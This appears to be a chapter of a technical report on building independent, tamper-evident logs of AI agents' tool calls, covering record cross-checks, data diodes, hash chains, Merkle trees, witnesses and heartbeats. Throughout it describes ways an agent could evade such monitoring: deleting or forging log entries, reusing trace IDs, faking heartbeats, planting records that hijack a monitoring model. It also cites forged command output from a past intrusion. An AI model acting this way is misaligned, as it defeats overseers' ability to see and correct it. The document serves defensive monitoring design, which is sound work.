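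The final `01` means that the harness may be keeping its own record of the call. Server software often follows this flag, so a harness that sends `00` can stop the MCP server from keeping one too. A monitor that needs independent records should ask the server's company to ignore the flag.

The MCP server can pass the identifier on to the tracker, but the tracker's audit log may have no field for it. In that case the monitor can use the ticket number, as in this invented example:

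| | Harness | MCP server | Issue tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | `8c1f…02d7` | `8c1f…02d7` | None |
| Own identifier | `call_c3` | Message 7 | Audit entry 90233 |
| Login | `ci-bot`, from the harness's settings | `ci-bot`, which the server checked | `mcp-service` |
| Time after 09:12:32 | 0.118 to 0.530 s | 0.204 to 0.471 s | 0.389 s |
| Ticket | T-481 | T-481 | T-481 |

The times fit inside one another, as they should if the clocks agree. The monitor can use the ticket number to match all three records, but the harness and the MCP server log it only if they keep results, which OpenTelemetry omits by default. Without the ticket number, the monitor has to match the records by time and title.

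The trace identifier is not evidence of who sent the request, because the harness chooses it and a compromised harness could reuse the identifier of an older, harmless call. The login that the MCP server checked is better evidence, unless someone has stolen it.

#### When the accounts disagree

Each pattern of missing entries has innocent explanations, which the monitor should check first:

| Harness | MCP server | Tracker | Innocent explanation | More serious explanation |
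|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | None | None | The user refused the call, or the request never arrived | The harness's record is false |
| Entry | Entry | None | The tracker's log does not cover new tickets | The server reported a ticket that it did not create |
| Entry | None | Entry | The server's record was lost | The request reached the tracker by another route |
| None | Entry | Entry | The harness's buffer was full | Something other than the harness used the login, or the harness withheld its record |

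Where a writer logs calls can also leave a gap in its records. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, which documents its Ruby software, describes a server that refuses a request with a malformed `_meta` field before any of the tool's code runs. If the company logs calls inside that code, it will have no entry for the refused request, but the harness will have an entry showing an error.

A contradiction between records is stronger evidence than a missing entry, because lost records can't explain it. If the harness's record gives the title "Login test fails" but the tracker's entry for T-481 contains a customer's password, the harness may have redacted its record, the MCP server may have changed the call, or someone may have forged a call. If the MCP server's entry also contains the password, the harness sent it, even though its own record doesn't show it.

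Agreement between the records is also limited as evidence, because they are not entirely independent. The MCP server copies its arguments from the harness's request, and the tracker gets them from the MCP server. If all three records contain the same title, that is fairly strong evidence that the title reached the tracker, but not that the model wrote it. To check that the model wrote it, the monitor would need a copy of the title from the model interface.

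The last row of the table, a ticket with no harness entry, is the most urgent. A program on the agent's machine may be using the login directly, in which case the harness won't log its later calls either. A host recorder could identify the process that opened the connection, and the operator could replace the login while the monitor investigates.

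## What does a one-way channel protect, and what does it cost?

The permissions on a shared store fail if its software or administrators fail. A *one-way channel* adds a second protection on the link itself by carrying records to the monitor and nothing back. Its strongest form is the *data diode*, a network device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A transmitter on the agent's end sends data to a receiver on the monitor's end, usually over a fibre-optic cable. The monitor's end has no working transmitter, and the agent's end has no receiver that the monitor can reach.

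### Building a diode

Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000, but the hardware is simple. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70 from an optical splitter and two media converters, which translate between copper network cable and fibre.

Of the two fibres in a normal link, Story and den Besten connected only the one that leads to the receiving converter, and they covered that converter's own transmitter with electrical tape. One complication was that a converter will not start sending until it detects a signal from the other end. The splitter gets around this by returning part of the sender's own light to it. (Splitters have other uses in monitoring: Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose them for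 a device that records hashes of a data centre's traffic.)

### Why TCP cannot cross, and how proxies help

A TCP connection starts with three messages. The client asks to connect, the server agrees, and the client confirms. The server's reply can't cross a diode, so the connection never opens. TLS also fails, because the client and server have to exchange key material.

UDP is a simpler protocol that sends separate packets, called *datagrams*, without waiting for a reply. But a sender normally finds the receiver's hardware address by sending a query over the local network, and a diode blocks the response. Someone therefore has to enter the address by hand, or the sender has to broadcast to every device on the link.

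Software that expects TCP can still use a diode if there is a proxy on each side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes such proxies for industrial control systems. For the harness's record of the ticket call, they would work like this:

1. The harness opens a TCP connection to the sending proxy and delivers the record. The proxy acknowledges it, as the monitor's store would.
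2. The proxy takes the record out of the TCP stream and splits it into numbered datagrams. It may also encrypt them and add error-correcting data.
3. The transmitter sends the datagrams over the fibre.
4. The receiving proxy puts the record back together and opens its own TCP connection to the store.
5. The store acknowledges the record to the receiving proxy, and the acknowledgement stops there.

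If the proxies encrypt the datagrams, somebody must install the key on both sides beforehand.

Logging works over a diode because the harness needs only an acknowledgement from the monitor, which the sending proxy can imitate. The ticket call itself could never cross a diode, because the agent needs the ticket number in reply and the proxy cannot supply it.

### What each side gains

Story and den Besten explain the benefits with two classic security models. In the Bell–LaPadula model, information that cannot leave a system stays confidential even if an intruder controls the system. In the Biba model, a system that receives nothing from less trustworthy systems cannot be compromised by them. When records flow from the agent to the monitor, the monitor gets the first protection and the agent's side gets the second:

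| | What the diode prevents on this link | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's store | The agent cannot log in, read records or copy keys | A harmful record can arrive |
| The agent's systems | The monitor cannot send commands, even if an intruder has taken it over | Secrets can leave along with the records |

An operator has good reason to refuse a monitor that could become a way into its network. A diode removes that objection, so the operator may be more likely to permit the monitor.

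#### Records that do harm on arrival

An attacker who receives no reply could still send a malformed record that exploits a flaw in the receiving proxy and perhaps deletes stored records, so the store still needs a retention lock.

A record can also contain an attack on whatever reads it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that expect attacks by governments, warns of inputs designed to compromise language models that review code. It requires companies to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until the data passes screening, but concedes that detecting such inputs reliably is an unsolved research problem. The rule concerns data entering a company, but a monitor that uses a language model to read tool calls has the same problem. If a record took over the monitor's model, the diode would stop the model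 from contacting the agent, but not from reporting a harmful call as harmless.

The diode also does not ensure that a record is true. The forged command output that METR found in the July transcripts would have passed through a diode unchanged.

#### Secrets that leave with the records

For an AI company, a diode that points outward is also a way for stolen data to leave. Thiergart and colleagues address this risk for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by having hardware limit the outgoing data rate. The same limit could work for a log. A diode running at 1 Gbit/s could carry out 1 terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. At 1 Mbit/s it would take about 93 days, and the link could still carry about 60 log records of 2 kilobytes every second.

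### Losing records without acknowledgements

Across a diode, the receiver cannot ask for a missing packet again, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance.

Suppose the link loses 1 datagram in 10,000 and each record fits in one datagram. Out of a million records, the monitor would miss about 100. If the proxy sends every datagram twice and losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is

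$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

The monitor would then lose about one record in 100 million, at the cost of twice the traffic.

But if losses come in bursts, losing the first copy makes losing the second more likely. Let $p$ be the chance of losing the first copy and $q$ the chance of losing the second when the first is already lost. The monitor loses the record with probability $pq$, and $q$ equals $p$ only if losses are independent. If the copies are sent back to back and half of the bursts that drop the first also drop the second, then $q = 0.5$. Doubling the traffic then only halves the losses, from 1 record in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

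#### Where the losses happen

Story and den Besten measured losses by sending 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data through their diode, repeating the transfer 10,000 times for most combinations of settings. In their Linux tests with a minimal program, 99.99% of the missing packets had reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because the receiving program was too slow to collect them. By default, Linux gives such a program a buffer of 213 kilobytes, which fills in less than 2 milliseconds at 1 Gbit/s.

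About one packet in 50 million was still lost. These losses were also clustered, with up to 109 packets missing from one transfer.

Slowing down the sender did not always help. When the receiving program used a single thread to collect packets and write them out, 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with 99.6% at full speed. With a separate thread for writing, all 10,000 transfers at 500 Mbit/s succeeded. Anyone building a monitor should therefore fix the receiving program before adding extra copies.

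#### Spacing the copies

pydiode, a program that Story and den Besten wrote, sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again. A burst has to be longer than 100 packets to destroy both copies of any one packet. On Linux at full speed, 38 of 10,000 transfers failed when pydiode sent everything once, and none failed when it sent everything twice. (A true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 would still be consistent with that result.)

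This spacing protects only against short bursts. With the large packets that pydiode uses on Linux, 100 packets take about a tenth of a second at 500 Mbit/s. If the monitor's machine restarts and is offline for a minute, it misses both copies. To cover longer gaps, the sending proxy could keep the day's records and resend them all at night. At 1 megabyte per second, a day's log is about 86 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk.

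#### Parity

*Parity* can repair losses with less extra traffic than a full second copy. In the simplest version, the sender combines three packets of equal length into a fourth with the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕:

$$P = A \oplus B \oplus C.$$

If $B$ is lost, the receiver can compute it as $P \oplus A \oplus C$. This requires one extra packet for every three and can repair only one lost packet in each group of four. Stronger codes add several repair packets to a larger group. With 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, the receiver can rebuild the group after losing any 32 of the 160.

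A long burst of packet loss can still overwhelm one group. The sender can avoid this by *interleaving*, or sending packets from different groups in turn. If it interleaves eight groups, a burst that drops 80 packets in a row removes ten from each.

Story and den Besten compared pydiode with two existing programs that use such codes, UDPcast and lidi. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, publishes lidi.

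| Program and setting on Linux | Extra data | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDPcast at 750 Mbit/s, no parity | None | 76.99% | 1.90 s |
| UDPcast at 750 Mbit/s, 32 repair packets per 128 | 25% | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, default setting | 2% | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, more repair data | 50% | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, sent once | None | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, sent twice | 100% | 100% | 2.35 s |

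lidi was the fastest program with no failures, but only after the researchers raised its repair data from 2% to 50%. It also depends on about 887,000 lines of other people's code, while pydiode has about 1,900 lines and needs only Python's standard library. The size matters on the monitor's side, where the receiving program handles data that an agent may have written. For an ordinary log, which needs far less than 1 Gbit/s, the smaller program seems the better choice.

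#### The sender never learns what arrived

Sequence numbers let the receiving proxy sort the datagrams, discard repeats and find gaps. pydiode also ends each transfer with a hash of all the data, so the receiver can tell whether its copy is correct. A log has no natural end, so the proxies would need to close a batch every few minutes and send its hash.

All of this information stays on the monitor's side. If the monitor's disk is full or its power is off, the sending proxy keeps acknowledging every record and the harness reports no errors. An operator that deletes its own copy after an acknowledged delivery could destroy the only one. Unlike CloudTrail, a proxy in front of a diode cannot detect a failed delivery, so a failure doesn't trigger a retry.

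The receiver can also get stuck without anyone noticing. In one test, a UDPcast receiver was still waiting hours after the sender had finished, apparently because it had missed the opening packet.

The simplest remedy is for the operator to keep its records for an agreed period and for the monitor's staff to telephone when something is missing. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump instead lets limited acknowledgements travel back. But intruders who control both sides can send messages through the pump by varying the delay before each acknowledgement.

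The monitor also cannot signal the sender to slow down. The link and the receiving program must handle peak traffic, or the sending proxy must hold the excess on disk. Without a limit for each writer, one agent that produces too many records could crowd out those of all the others.

### Physical and software enforcement

Software can make a channel behave as one-way in several ways, and each way gives the monitor something different to trust.

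A firewall rule can allow only connections that the agent's side opens, but TCP still carries acknowledgements and replies back to the agent. A stricter rule can block all return traffic, but anyone who can change the rule or exploit a flaw in the firewall can remove that restriction. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* calls the software rules a firewall's greatest strength and weakness.

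A write-only interface relies on permissions like those on the shared store. The store replies to each delivery so that the sender can retry when needed.

On a single machine, the kernel can mark a log file as append-only, so programs can add lines but not alter existing ones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends append-only or tamper-evident storage for agents, and finds that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite.

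| Enforcement | Can the sender confirm delivery? | What the monitor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | No | The wiring, and the absence of any other connection |
| Firewall rule that allows outgoing TCP | Yes | The firewall's software and everyone who can change its rules |
| Write-only interface | Yes | The store's permission checks and its administrators |
| Append-only file | Yes | The kernel, and that the agent never gets root access |

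NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues quote, rates separation by hardware as stronger than separation by software. If the hardware has no transmitter for the return direction, an intruder can't remotely reconfigure it to send data that way.

A diode controls only its own cable. Story and den Besten's two test machines were also connected by an ordinary network cable, for running the experiment, and both were on the campus network. This did no harm in a laboratory, but in a real deployment data could bypass the diode through either connection. Somebody therefore has to inspect the whole installation, including the piece of tape. A buyer should also check how a product works, because some "logical" diodes enforce the direction in software.

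Operators who rent cloud machines cannot install a diode next to them. The monitor could still place one in its own building, between the store and a machine that receives records over the internet. An agent that took over the receiving machine could then read new records as they came in, but not those already in the store.

A write-only interface in a separate account is probably the better choice for most operators, because it can confirm delivery and so prevent lost records, which are the more common problem. A diode makes sense if the store holds very sensitive data, or if the operator would otherwise refuse to let an outside monitor connect.

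### Evidence from industry and nuclear plants

Industrial sites use diodes to let people observe a system without giving them a way into it, and a monitor of AI agents would use them for much the same purpose. The US Department of Homeland Security advises operators to provide "monitoring only" access through diodes where possible. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells diodes, quotes this advice in *Implementing DHS Best Practices to Secure Industrial Control Systems*. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, describes one-way methods for sending data from the systems that run a plant to the systems that monitor and diagnose it.

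In 2013, a French working group led by ANSSI accepted only one-way technology, not firewalls, for connecting the most critical class of industrial network, such as railway switching, to a less critical one. The *Data Diode Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) requires both physical and logical isolation.

Story and den Besten find frequent mentions of diodes in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) documents on power plants. Not every mention is a legal requirement, since the NRC states that compliance with its regulatory guides is not required and accepts other methods if a plant can justify them. Diodes are less common outside nuclear power and government. Story and den Besten cite an industry report that found lower adoption of diodes than of other security technologies and suggested cost and complexity as reasons.

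This experience applies only partly to AI agents. Much of the data a plant sends out consists of measurements, and losing one temperature reading hardly matters if another follows a second later. A tool call happens once, so a lost record leaves a permanent gap unless another party kept a copy.

No organisation appears to have publicly reported using a data diode for an AI agent's logs. The closest proposal is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which suggests that diodes could continuously send auditors a small amount of information agreed in advance with the company. Auditors could use it to check, for example, that a data centre was still running a model they had examined and not training a new one. A full record of tool calls would be much larger and contain free text, so the company would find it far harder to agree in advance on what may leave.

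## How can the monitor show that a stored record has not been changed?

A data diode can keep the agent out of the monitor's store, but the monitor's staff still have access to it. If the operator later disputes an entry, the monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the monitor. A retention lock helps, but then everyone has to trust the company that runs the store. Cryptographic methods can instead make the log tamper-evident, so that changing or deleting an entry leaves a mismatch others can detect.

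These methods rely on hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes from a text of any length. No one has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the texts almost certainly do too. The *keeper* of a log is whoever can write to the store, which may be the monitor, the operator or a company that one of them has hired.

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If $X_i$ is the record of call number $i$, $C_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and ‖ joins two texts, the hash of the new entry is

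$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i).$$

For the coding agent's three calls, a chain might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Record | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `settings.toml` | `0000` | `a41c` |
| 2 | Ran `run_tests.sh` | `a41c` | `09be` |
| 3 | Created ticket T-481 | `09be` | `d752` |

If someone edits entry 2 to name a different script, its hash changes, but entry 3 still contains `09be`. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash as well. A monitor that has kept only `d752` can therefore detect a change to any of the three entries.

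The hash depends on the exact bytes, which can cause false alarms about tampering. If two programs write the same JSON record with its fields in different orders, the hashes will differ. A log format therefore has to specify exactly how each record is written before it is hashed.

The main weakness of a hash chain is that its formula contains no secret. A keeper who wants to hide the test run can delete entry 2, put `a41c` into entry 3 and compute a new final hash. The shortened chain passes every check. To hide the ticket, the keeper only has to delete entry 3. Nobody could detect either change without a copy of `d752` stored somewhere the keeper can't reach.

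### Keys that the recorder destroys

A *message authentication code* is a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the recorder adds one to each entry, an intruder without the key cannot change an entry and compute a new code to match. But the recorder needs the key to compute the codes, so an intruder who takes over its machine normally gets the key too.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a solution in 1998. The recorder uses each key for one entry only and then destroys it. Their scheme also encrypts the entries, but the part that detects tampering works roughly like this:

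1. The monitor and the recorder share a first key, $A_1$.
2. For entry $j$, the recorder computes the chain hash $C_j$ and adds the code $Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(C_j)$.
3. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$.
4. The monitor later computes all the keys from $A_1$ and checks the codes.

Suppose the coding agent takes over the recorder's machine just after the test run. It finds $A_3$ there, but it cannot reverse the hash function to get $A_2$ or $A_1$, so it cannot replace the first two entries with false ones that pass the check. It can still delete those entries, and it can write anything it likes as entry 3.

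Bellare and Yee developed a similar method in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), first written in 1998 as well. Their more general design changes the key once per time period, as Hoang, Wu and Yuan explain in *Faster Yet Safer*. An intruder who finds the current key can then forge every entry from that period, including those made before the break-in. Using a new key for each entry protects those earlier entries.

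#### Cutting off the newest entries

An intruder can also delete the most recent entries and write nothing further. If the coding agent deletes entry 2, the log ends with entry 1, whose code is still valid. Schneier and Kelsey's recorder adds a special closing entry when it finishes and erases the last key, so a finished log without that entry is suspicious. While the log is still open, the lack of a closing entry doesn't indicate a deletion.

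Hoang and colleagues address this in their system QuickLog2 by storing one combined code for the whole log instead of a code for each entry. The recorder updates the combined code $T$ with the exclusive-or operation:

$$T \leftarrow T \oplus Z_j.$$

To hide entry 2, the agent would have to remove $Z_2$ from $T$. The machine no longer has $Z_2$ or the key that produced it, so the agent cannot compute what $T$ should be without that entry. The calculation takes 205 nanoseconds for a 256-byte message, which is fast enough for busy machines.

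#### Entries that have no code yet

The codes protect a record only after the recorder has computed them. Hoang and colleagues describe an attack by Paccagnella and colleagues on Linux records that are still waiting in a queue. An intruder causes a burst of events, gains root access and edits the records of the break-in before the recorder computes their codes. The attack worked against every earlier logging system for Linux.

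Paccagnella and colleagues then built KennyLoggings, which computes the code inside the kernel before the record enters the queue. It added 8% to 11% to the running time of programs that produce many log entries. QuickLog2 does the same with less overhead.

#### Who has the keys

These methods protect the log from an agent that breaks in, but not from an operator that controls the recorder from the start. The operator could save $A_1$ before the recorder erases it and use it to rewrite the whole log a year later.

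The monitor also has $A_1$, so it can forge codes as well as check them, and a valid code will not convince a court that suspects the monitor. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that the public cannot verify logs of this kind. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from checking it. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. Yavuz and colleagues warn that such signatures require much more computation.

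Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each entry immediately to a trusted machine if a fast, reliable connection to it is always available. For a monitor that normally receives records within seconds, keyed codes are therefore most useful for records that pile up on the agent's machine during an outage.

### Merkle trees

Suppose an outsider wants to check one entry in a log of a million. With a hash chain, the outsider needs a hash for every later entry, or about half the log on average. A *Merkle tree* makes this much cheaper by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates. This last hash is the *root*. With the upload of the test report as a fourth call, the coding agent's log would form this tree:

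```text
                root
              /      \
            e          f
          /   \      /   \
         a     b    c     d
         |     |    |     |
       read  tests ticket upload
```

The formulas are

$$a = H(0 \,\|\, X_1), \qquad e = H(1 \,\|\, a \,\|\, b), \qquad \text{root} = H(1 \,\|\, e \,\|\, f),$$

and the other hashes follow the same pattern. The 0 marks a record and the 1 marks a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

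To prove that the log includes the ticket call, the keeper sends the record together with $d$ and $e$. The outsider

1. hashes the record to get $c$;
2. combines $c$ and $d$ to get $f$;
3. combines $e$ and $f$, and compares the result with the root.

This *inclusion proof* contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, they take up 640 bytes.

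| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof in a Merkle tree | Average proof in a hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| 17,613, as in the July intrusion | 15 hashes, 480 bytes | About 8,800 hashes, 282 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 500,000 hashes, 16 megabytes |
| 80 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 40 million hashes, 1.3 gigabytes |

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a prototype and tested it on a log of 80 million events. A complete proof was 3,100 bytes long, which is more than the calculation above gives, partly because their proofs also include hashes for the path to the newest entry.

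#### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

A root fixes the contents of the log at one moment. The keeper could later rewrite entry 1, build a new tree and sign its root, and every inclusion proof for the new tree would still verify. To detect this, a reader has to compare the new root with an old one.

Crosby and Wallach's *history tree* makes the comparison possible without sending the log again. It treats unused places in the tree as empty, written □. The roots after the third and fourth calls are then

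$$R_3 = H\big(1 \,\|\, e \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, c \,\|\, □)\big), \qquad R_4 = H\big(1 \,\|\, e \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, c \,\|\, d)\big).$$

A reader who has both roots asks the keeper for $c$, $d$ and $e$, and puts them into both formulas. If the results match the roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions, even though the reader has received none of them. If the keeper had changed entry 1 between the two versions, no single value of $e$ would produce both $R_3$ and $R_4$. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs at most 40 hashes.

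The prototype could add 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if the signing took place elsewhere. These rates are plenty for tool calls but far too slow to record every system call on a busy machine, so a host recorder would have to sign events in batches.

### Witnesses and conflicting views

Even with a history tree, a dishonest keeper can maintain two logs. It might show the monitor a log that includes the ticket call and show a customer one that leaves it out. Each log would be consistent, with valid signatures and proofs, so neither reader could detect the problem alone.

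A *witness* can prevent this if it is independent of the keeper. It doesn't need the log itself, only a *signed summary* containing the number of entries, the root and the time. The procedure could be:

1. The keeper signs a summary and sends it to the witness, with a proof that the log extends the one in the previous summary.
2. The witness checks the signature and the proof, then stores the summary.
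3. A reader who later receives the log from the keeper compares it with the summary from the witness.

If two readers have signed summaries with the same number of entries but different roots, the signatures prove that the keeper made two versions of the log. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can ask the keeper for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which it cannot produce if the logs conflict.

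Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass on the summaries they receive, or that the keeper publish each summary where everyone will find the same copy. At least one honest party has to check the summaries. Schneier and Kelsey propose that several recorders store each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that someone who wanted to alter an old entry would have to alter the other logs as well.

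A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time. It is a weaker substitute for a witness because it doesn't compare one log with another. Its signature can show that a log existed by a given time, but the keeper could get timestamps for two conflicting logs and decide later which one to show.

#### How often to check

Stored summaries are useful only if somebody checks them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a keeper who knows nobody will check a particular summary can tamper with the entries it covers. Random checks discourage repeated tampering but can easily miss a single case. An auditor who checks 10% of summaries has a 90% chance of missing a single false one. If 50 are false, the chance of missing them all is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

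#### How long recent entries stay open

Until the witness receives a summary that covers an entry, the keeper can still rewrite it unnoticed. If summaries go out every hour on the hour, the keeper has more than 47 minutes to alter the entry for the ticket, which the agent created at 09:12:32. (CloudTrail's hourly digest files leave a similar gap.)

On the busiest day of the July intrusion, one summary a day would have left the records of all 7,677 recovered actions open to undetected changes until the day ended. Hourly summaries would have left about 320 records open to such changes at a time, and summaries every minute would have left about five.

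Summaries are small enough to send often. Each one holds an 8-byte count, an 8-byte time, a 32-byte root and a 64-byte signature, 112 bytes in all. Sending one a minute takes about 160 kilobytes a day, plus the proofs. The witness can be behind a one-way channel, as long as the keeper sends a proof with each summary without waiting for a request.

### Proposals for AI agents

#### Agent Audit Trail

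Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for AI agents. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. Each record is a JSON object that contains the hash of the previous one. With most of its fields left out, the record of the ticket request might look like this:

```json
{ "action_type": "tool_call",
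  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "create_ticket",
    "parameters_hash": "5c0e91…" },
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "recording_component": "urn:recorder:monitor.example",
  "prev_hash": "09be72…" }
```

The ticket's title is missing because Sharif forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log. The operator may keep them elsewhere, linked by the record's identifier.

Signatures are optional, and without them whoever keeps the log can rewrite the whole chain. The agent may keep its own log at the two lowest of five "trust levels". From the third level up, Sharif recommends, but does not require, a separate recorder with its own key. He argues that such a recorder has no incentive to leave out records. This is reasonable if an outside body runs the recorder, but not if the operator does.

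The draft is also inconsistent about these keys. A separate recorder should sign with its own key, but the instructions for checking a log use the agent's public key. A program that followed those instructions literally would reject the separate recorder's signatures.

Each session should end with a hash that covers the earlier records, and Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate system. But if nobody stores an earlier hash, someone could rewrite any entry until the session ends. In a session as long as the July campaign, that would be about 108 hours.

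For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. This puts the recorder in the data path, so a monitor outside that path could use the rest of the format but could not meet this requirement.

Privacy law may require the keeper to delete a record. Sharif's solution is to replace it with a *tombstone*, a record that contains the old record's hash, so the next record still has something to match. However, the tombstone keeps the old signature, which covers the deleted text but not the reason for deleting it. A keeper could remove an embarrassing call and give privacy as the reason, and a reader could tell that a record was gone but not whether the reason was true.

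#### Halo-record

Halo-record is an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals in a hash chain. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, anyone with the file can check the chain without a key or an account. However, anyone who can write to the file can delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain.

Kuan relies on a witness outside the operator's control, which stores the number of records and the latest hash. A reader can recompute the chain up to that number and compare the result with the stored hash. If the operator runs the witness, the comparison proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. That service will be only as trustworthy as it is independent of the operators who pay for it. He says adoption is still at an early stage.

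The package runs inside the agent's program, but it can also import records from other sources, such as gateway logs. A monitor could therefore use it to chain copies taken outside the agent's reach.

#### Signed receipts

A *signed receipt* is a statement that a certain request received a certain result, signed by someone other than the agent. ArkForge, in *How to add cryptographic receipts to every MCP tool call*, describes a service that it sells for this purpose. In the running example, the ticket company would change its MCP server to send requests to the issue tracker through ArkForge's proxy. The proxy would then

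1. forward the request and receive the tracker's reply;
2. compute a hash of each and sign them with ArkForge's private key;
3. get a timestamp from an outside authority and add the receipt to Rekor, a public append-only log;
4. return the reply with a link to the receipt.

Anyone can check the signature with ArkForge's public key. But to confirm what the agent wrote, they also need the original text, because the receipt contains only hashes.

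Only ArkForge's proxy handles the request and the reply, so it is misleading for ArkForge to count its own signature, the timestamp and the public log as three independent witnesses to the call. The timestamp and the log can show when the receipt existed and that nobody has altered it since, but not that ArkForge recorded the call correctly. The proxy is also in the data path, and a call that the developer forgets to route through it gets no receipt.

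A receipt would be stronger evidence if the ticket company signed it with its own key, since that company carries out the request. The monitor could then check the harness's record without a proxy or access to the company's logs. ArkForge notes that MCP has no built-in way to prove what happened in a call, so each company would have to add its own.

The three proposals give outsiders different things to check:

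| Proposal | Who holds the signing key | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | The agent or a separate recorder, if they sign at all | The chain and any signatures; a rewritten chain only with a hash stored elsewhere |
| Halo-record | Nobody | The chain; a rewritten chain only with an independent witness |
| ArkForge's receipts | ArkForge | Each receipt, but not whether the operator has produced all of them |

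A valid signature identifies a key, but it may not identify the person for whom the agent acted. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, limit it to what that person authorised and let them contest it afterwards.

### False entries and missing calls

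All these methods protect an entry only after a recorder has written it. John Kelsey warned that his own method works only if the machine writes accurate entries in the first place (message quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). The forged command output that METR found in the July transcripts would have fitted into a hash chain like any other result, and a witness would have accepted the summary.

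Schneier and Kelsey describe an attacker who misleads investigators about the time of a break-in by leaving the real one out of the log and recording a fake one hours later. Investigators might then trust everything the machine wrote between the real break-in and the fake one.

Frequent summaries make it harder to falsify the record. If a witness receives one every minute, a dishonest operator has to falsify an entry before anyone knows whether that call will matter. An operator that deletes entries only after an incident will be too late, because the witness will already hold a summary that covers them.

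But no summary can reveal a call that never had an entry. If the harness fails to record the ticket call, the chain links the test run directly to the upload, and every hash is correct. The witness's count is also correct, because the witness counts entries, not calls. To find the missing call, the monitor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the tracker's own record of T-481.

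## How can the monitor find out that records are missing, late or out of order?

The monitor has to count records to find a call that has no entry in the log. It can check the records it receives against numbers the recorder assigned, another party's records, or test calls the monitor arranged.

### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

A recorder can give each record the next whole number as soon as it takes the copy. Suppose the coding agent's file read, test run, ticket and upload get the numbers 41 to 44. A monitor that receives 41, 43 and 44 can tell that one record is missing and where it belongs.

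Sequence numbers reveal missing records only if the recorder assigns them before anything can discard a record. If the store numbered records on arrival, the ones that arrived would be numbered consecutively, and a lost record would leave no gap. A filter that removes a record should leave a placeholder with the record's number and the reason for removal, so that the monitor doesn't mistake the removal for a loss.

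If a recorder restarts and numbers its records from 1 again, the new records could look like copies of old ones, so each series needs its own identifier. The first record of a new series should also contain the last number of the old series. If a crash erased that number, the monitor cannot tell how many records the old series had.

Sequence numbers reveal a missing record only when a later record arrives. If record 44 is lost and the agent then stops, the monitor has an unbroken series from 41 to 43. To cover this case, the recorder can send a *heartbeat*, a short message sent at regular intervals even when the agent is idle. Each heartbeat should include the latest sequence number assigned, because without it the message only confirms that the recorder is running. In this example, a heartbeat with the number 44 would reveal the missing record.

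Suppose the recorder sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the monitor raises an alarm when three fail to arrive. The alarm comes 60 to 90 seconds after the recorder fails, depending on when the last heartbeat went out. At the average pace of the July intrusion, the agents would take about four actions in 90 seconds.

Heartbeats should go through the same buffer and connection as the records. Otherwise they could keep arriving while the records are stuck. They should also come from the part of the recorder that takes the copies. Otherwise, on the agent's machine for example, the program that sends events could keep sending normal-looking heartbeats after someone had detached the kernel probes.

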